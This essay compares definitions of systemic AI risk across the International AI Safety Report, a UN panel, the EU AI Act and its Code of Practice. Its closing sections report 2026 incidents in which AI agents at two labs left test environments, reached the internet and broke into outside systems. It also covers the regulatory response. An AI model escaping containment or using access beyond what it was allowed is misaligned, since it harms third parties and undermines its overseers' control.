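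The 2026 edition acknowledges in a footnote that the 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The change of focus does not mean that these problems have shrunk. The 2025 edition reported that AI's demand for energy was growing and that some developers' emissions had risen despite their net-zero pledges.

The word "emerging" does not fully explain the selection. Of the harms that the 2025 edition listed as already well established, the 2026 edition still covers scams, sexual images made without consent and unreliability, but has dropped biased outputs and privacy violations. The Bletchley Declaration may explain the selection better. Governments issued it at the 2023 summit, and the 2026 edition cites it to justify its focus. The declaration associated the frontier of AI with misuse, control and cybersecurity, and recognised human rights, fairness, accountability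 and privacy as broader concerns.

Bengio and colleagues want their work to complement assessments of these broader concerns, such as those from the UN's scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established the 40-member panel in 2025. Bengio, who also leads the Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

The panel published its first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), five months after the 2026 edition. They cover several subjects that the Report had dropped. On the global divide, the panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel therefore treats the divide as unequal influence over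 how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it.

It also warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability. In discussing training data, it says that models may reflect dominant languages and perspectives and marginalise others, a point the Report used to discuss under bias. Its seven domains of findings include human rights and the environment.

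The two projects overlap, since the United Nations panel also covers economic effects and individual autonomy, the two subjects that the Report kept as systemic risks. The panel doesn't promise to cover everything the Report left out, because it concentrates on what it considers the most pressing opportunities and risks. Its coverage is also much shorter so far, with about three pages on security, systems and the environment together, whereas the 2025 edition of the Report gave the environment alone about eleven. According to the web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel will publish thematic briefs on fast-moving issues, and its next annual report will inform a UN dialogue in New York in May 2027.

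## The EU AI Act: systemic risk as a property of the most capable models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, uses two labels that are easy to confuse. Software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" because of its use, and the general-purpose model inside it may also pose "systemic risk" because of its capabilities. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, the systemic label applies before any specific deployment, to capabilities that could have widespread effects. The Report, by contrast, reserves the term for risks that come from widespread deployment.

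### Three conditions

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact ..." of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* reproduces this definition.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models on record, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. (A recital is an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law.) It is harder to define when a risk is "specific" to these capabilities. If the word excluded every kind of risk that older models also pose, almost no risks would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. If it only required that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, whether or not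 other models have it, ordinary text generation would be enough. Hacker and colleagues choose a reading between these two, in which a risk qualifies if the most advanced models significantly increase it. They would have preferred a more open rule, but this reading fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

On that reading, the translator's loss is probably not systemic if older models already translate well enough to replace her, no matter how many other translators are also replaced. Job losses might be systemic if only the newest models can do the work.

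The impact on the Union market, meaning the EU's single market, can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since either is enough, a model with few users can qualify if one of them could use it to make a dangerous pathogen. Hacker and colleagues worry that courts could read "market" in a purely economic sense, because the Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. They favour a broader reading that treats fundamental rights as part of the market's legal framework. Biased hiring software would qualify even under the purely economic reading, because it keeps employers from matching people with the right jobs.

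The value chain runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build products on it to their customers. A flaw in the model can reach all of them, much as a fall in a bond's price causes losses at every bank that holds it. But the definition in Article 3(65) does not require contagion. Recital 110 mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, but as one example among many.

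### The threshold

Under Article 51, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. There is also a shortcut. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the number:

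training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The smaller model would exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

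The rule of thumb covers only the main training run. According to the European Commission, the legal count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer who finishes the main run just under the threshold may exceed it later. The count stops at deployment. This is a growing weakness because, according to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have increasingly come from extra computation when models are used, as well as from training after the main run.

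The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the quality and size of the training data, the number of business and private users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The number of users is the part of the Act closest to the Report's idea of widespread deployment. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities alone should not be enough, since a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk.

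The threshold of 10²⁵ operations may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice raised this concern in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but estimates suggested hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can amend the threshold.

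The Act's systemic-risk category covers only "general-purpose" models, so it may leave out some dangerous ones. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model of proteins, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, but that the Act is ambiguous about whether a biological model is general enough to count. This is less of a problem under the Report's definition, because the 2026 edition treats models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecules as general-purpose AI.

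### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the content it used for training. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and misuse (Insurance Journal, 2025).

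The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns these duties into a procedure. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Before release, a signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, develops scenarios for each, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the results with a set of risk tiers, which must include at least one that the model has not reached. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. In most cases, independent evaluators must also test the model.

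BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a two-day deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Four risks that the Report files elsewhere

The Code names four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess. None of them is a systemic risk in the Report.

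| Risk | In the Code of Practice | In the Report's 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use (biological and chemical weapons) |
| Cyber offence | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Harmful manipulation | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk | Malfunction |
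| Job losses | Not named; "economic security" comes closest | Systemic risk |
| Loss of human autonomy | Not named; "public mental health" comes closest | Systemic risk |

Signatories must also look beyond these four. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, an appendix lists five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to the environment and economic security, and the concentration of power. It does not mention employment, though mass job losses would plausibly threaten economic security. A risk from this list counts as systemic only if it meets all three conditions of Article 3(65). Large job losses might well meet them, since more capable models can take over more work, the effect on the market would be direct, and one model can reach many employers through the products built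 on it.

This may not help workers. The signatory decides which of the additional risks are systemic, and Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, will give much attention to risks outside the four. They believe environmental damage should count as systemic, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy. The Code's safety measures, such as filters and training a model to refuse requests, would also do little to prevent job losses. Bengio and colleagues write that layered safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less against systemic risks in the Report's sense.

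*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) notes that Bengio, the Report's chair, also chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation for systemic risk. The difference in vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be an oversight. The Code's drafters had to follow the Act's definition, while the Report's writers could choose their own.

Both full editions of the Report correctly say that the Act uses the term differently. The 2025 edition's own definition includes the phrase "beyond the capabilities of individual models" and is close to the reverse of Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to those capabilities. The 2026 edition is less exact about the EU meaning, which it describes as "risks of large-scale harm". Those words match an explanation by the European Commission and are not in Article 3(65). The Commission's sentence also requires the harm to come from the most advanced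 models or from others with an equivalent impact. Omitting that requirement hides the contrast with the Report's meaning, since mass unemployment would also be a large-scale harm.

### A broader list from the same definition

Researchers who adopted the Act's definition have arrived at a much longer list than the Code's. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed how academic authors describe these risks. They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts. The team then checked 112 documents in full and kept 86, from which it drew 13 categories of risk:

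- control, security and warfare
- democracy, fundamental rights, discrimination and information
- the economy, the environment and the concentration of power
- failures of governance, irreversible social change and harms to non-humans

The economic category includes job losses, inequality and instability in the financial system, so the taxonomy covers subjects from both the Report and finance. The taxonomy also lists 50 sources of risk, including the ability to automate jobs, dependence on a few providers and "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models.

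The list is so broad partly because Uuk and colleagues quote Article 3(65) in full but then take "systemic" to mean large-scale and societal, dropping the condition that the risk be specific to the most advanced models. Their search terms included "structural risk", "societal harm" and "existential risk" as well as "systemic risk". They describe systemic risks as usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event, though a chemical attack would not fit that description well.

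The taxonomy covers what academics discuss, not how plausible each risk is. It is based on a rapid first reading of documents, many of which had not been peer reviewed. It is better evidence of how widely researchers use the term than of which risks the law covers.

### Criticism from finance and platform law

Hacker and colleagues argue that the EU had already done better in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. The DSA places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess four groups of systemic risk:

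- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health and minors, and harm from gender-based violence

Hacker and colleagues warn that a model may lose its systemic-risk classification under the AI Act when better models appear, even though neither the model nor its uses have changed. They add that less advanced image models have already caused serious harm by producing fake nude pictures of real people. Under the DSA, a platform does not escape its duties because a competitor builds something more advanced. However, the DSA gives no general definition of systemic risk, and other critics complain that this invites political pressure and bargaining with the platforms.

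In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, the rate of made-up information fell from 40% with GPT-3.5 to 29% with its successor, GPT-4. The better model therefore seems to pose less risk of false statements, which makes it hard to call that risk specific to advanced models. Hacker and colleagues see at best a narrow basis for doing so in the argument that people are more likely to believe and act on a better model's fluent errors.

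Hacker and colleagues also note that financial regulators look for danger in the links between institutions, whereas the AI Act has regulators look for it in a single model. In the earlier example, an inspector who examined only Bank C's own business would not have foreseen its failure. The researchers therefore want AI regulators to look at several levels, including a single widely used model, several models that fail in the same way, and models that companies build into platforms or public institutions. For example, when the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X, the platform helped turn the model's output into a mass harm.

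### The case for looking at capabilities

A definition based on capabilities gives a regulator a particular model to examine and a particular company to hold responsible, and it allows action before any harm occurs. For example, evaluators can test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, and the provider can withhold the model if it does. No comparable test can show whether a labour market will adjust to the model, and if it does not, thousands of employers will have contributed to the harm.

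Measures aimed at providers may also help with some risks to society. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 such measures. The experts considered four risks that the Act mentions: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For each risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. These are opinions based on the assumption that companies would carry out the measures well, and only 7.9% of the experts came from industry.

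Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit duties to certain models. Doing so spares small companies, draws a clear line and concentrates enforcement where the risk is likely to be greatest. But they object that the Act builds this limit into its definition of systemic risk. The Act could instead recognise that many models pose such risks and state separately which providers have duties. This seems the better design, since the regulator would still have a specific model and provider to oversee, and a model's absence from the list would not imply that it was harmless.

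### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in 2025, the Commission also sought to make the AI Office the central supervisor of AI systems built on general-purpose models. This change concerns who supervises those systems and does not address what counts as a systemic risk.

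Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to the first test of the new powers. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information. The Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The duties for models with systemic risk cover similar subjects. In early December, Stanciuc reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

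It is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Euronews raised the question in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Although Recital 110 describes systemic risks as arising along a model's entire lifecycle, and signatories to the Code are expected to assess them during development, a recital only explains the law and the Code is voluntary, so neither can override the exemption.

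Under the Report's definitions, the incidents were malfunctions, because the agents did something their developers had not intended. They would also count as loss of control only if nobody had a clear way to stop the agents. Under the Code, the incidents are relevant to two specified systemic risks, loss of control and cyber offence, even though the agents were in testing and a single break-in would not necessarily affect society as a whole. A bank supervisor would not call the incidents systemic unless they disrupted financial services.

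The UN's scientific panel has pointed out that a local AI failure could cross borders. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and according to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.
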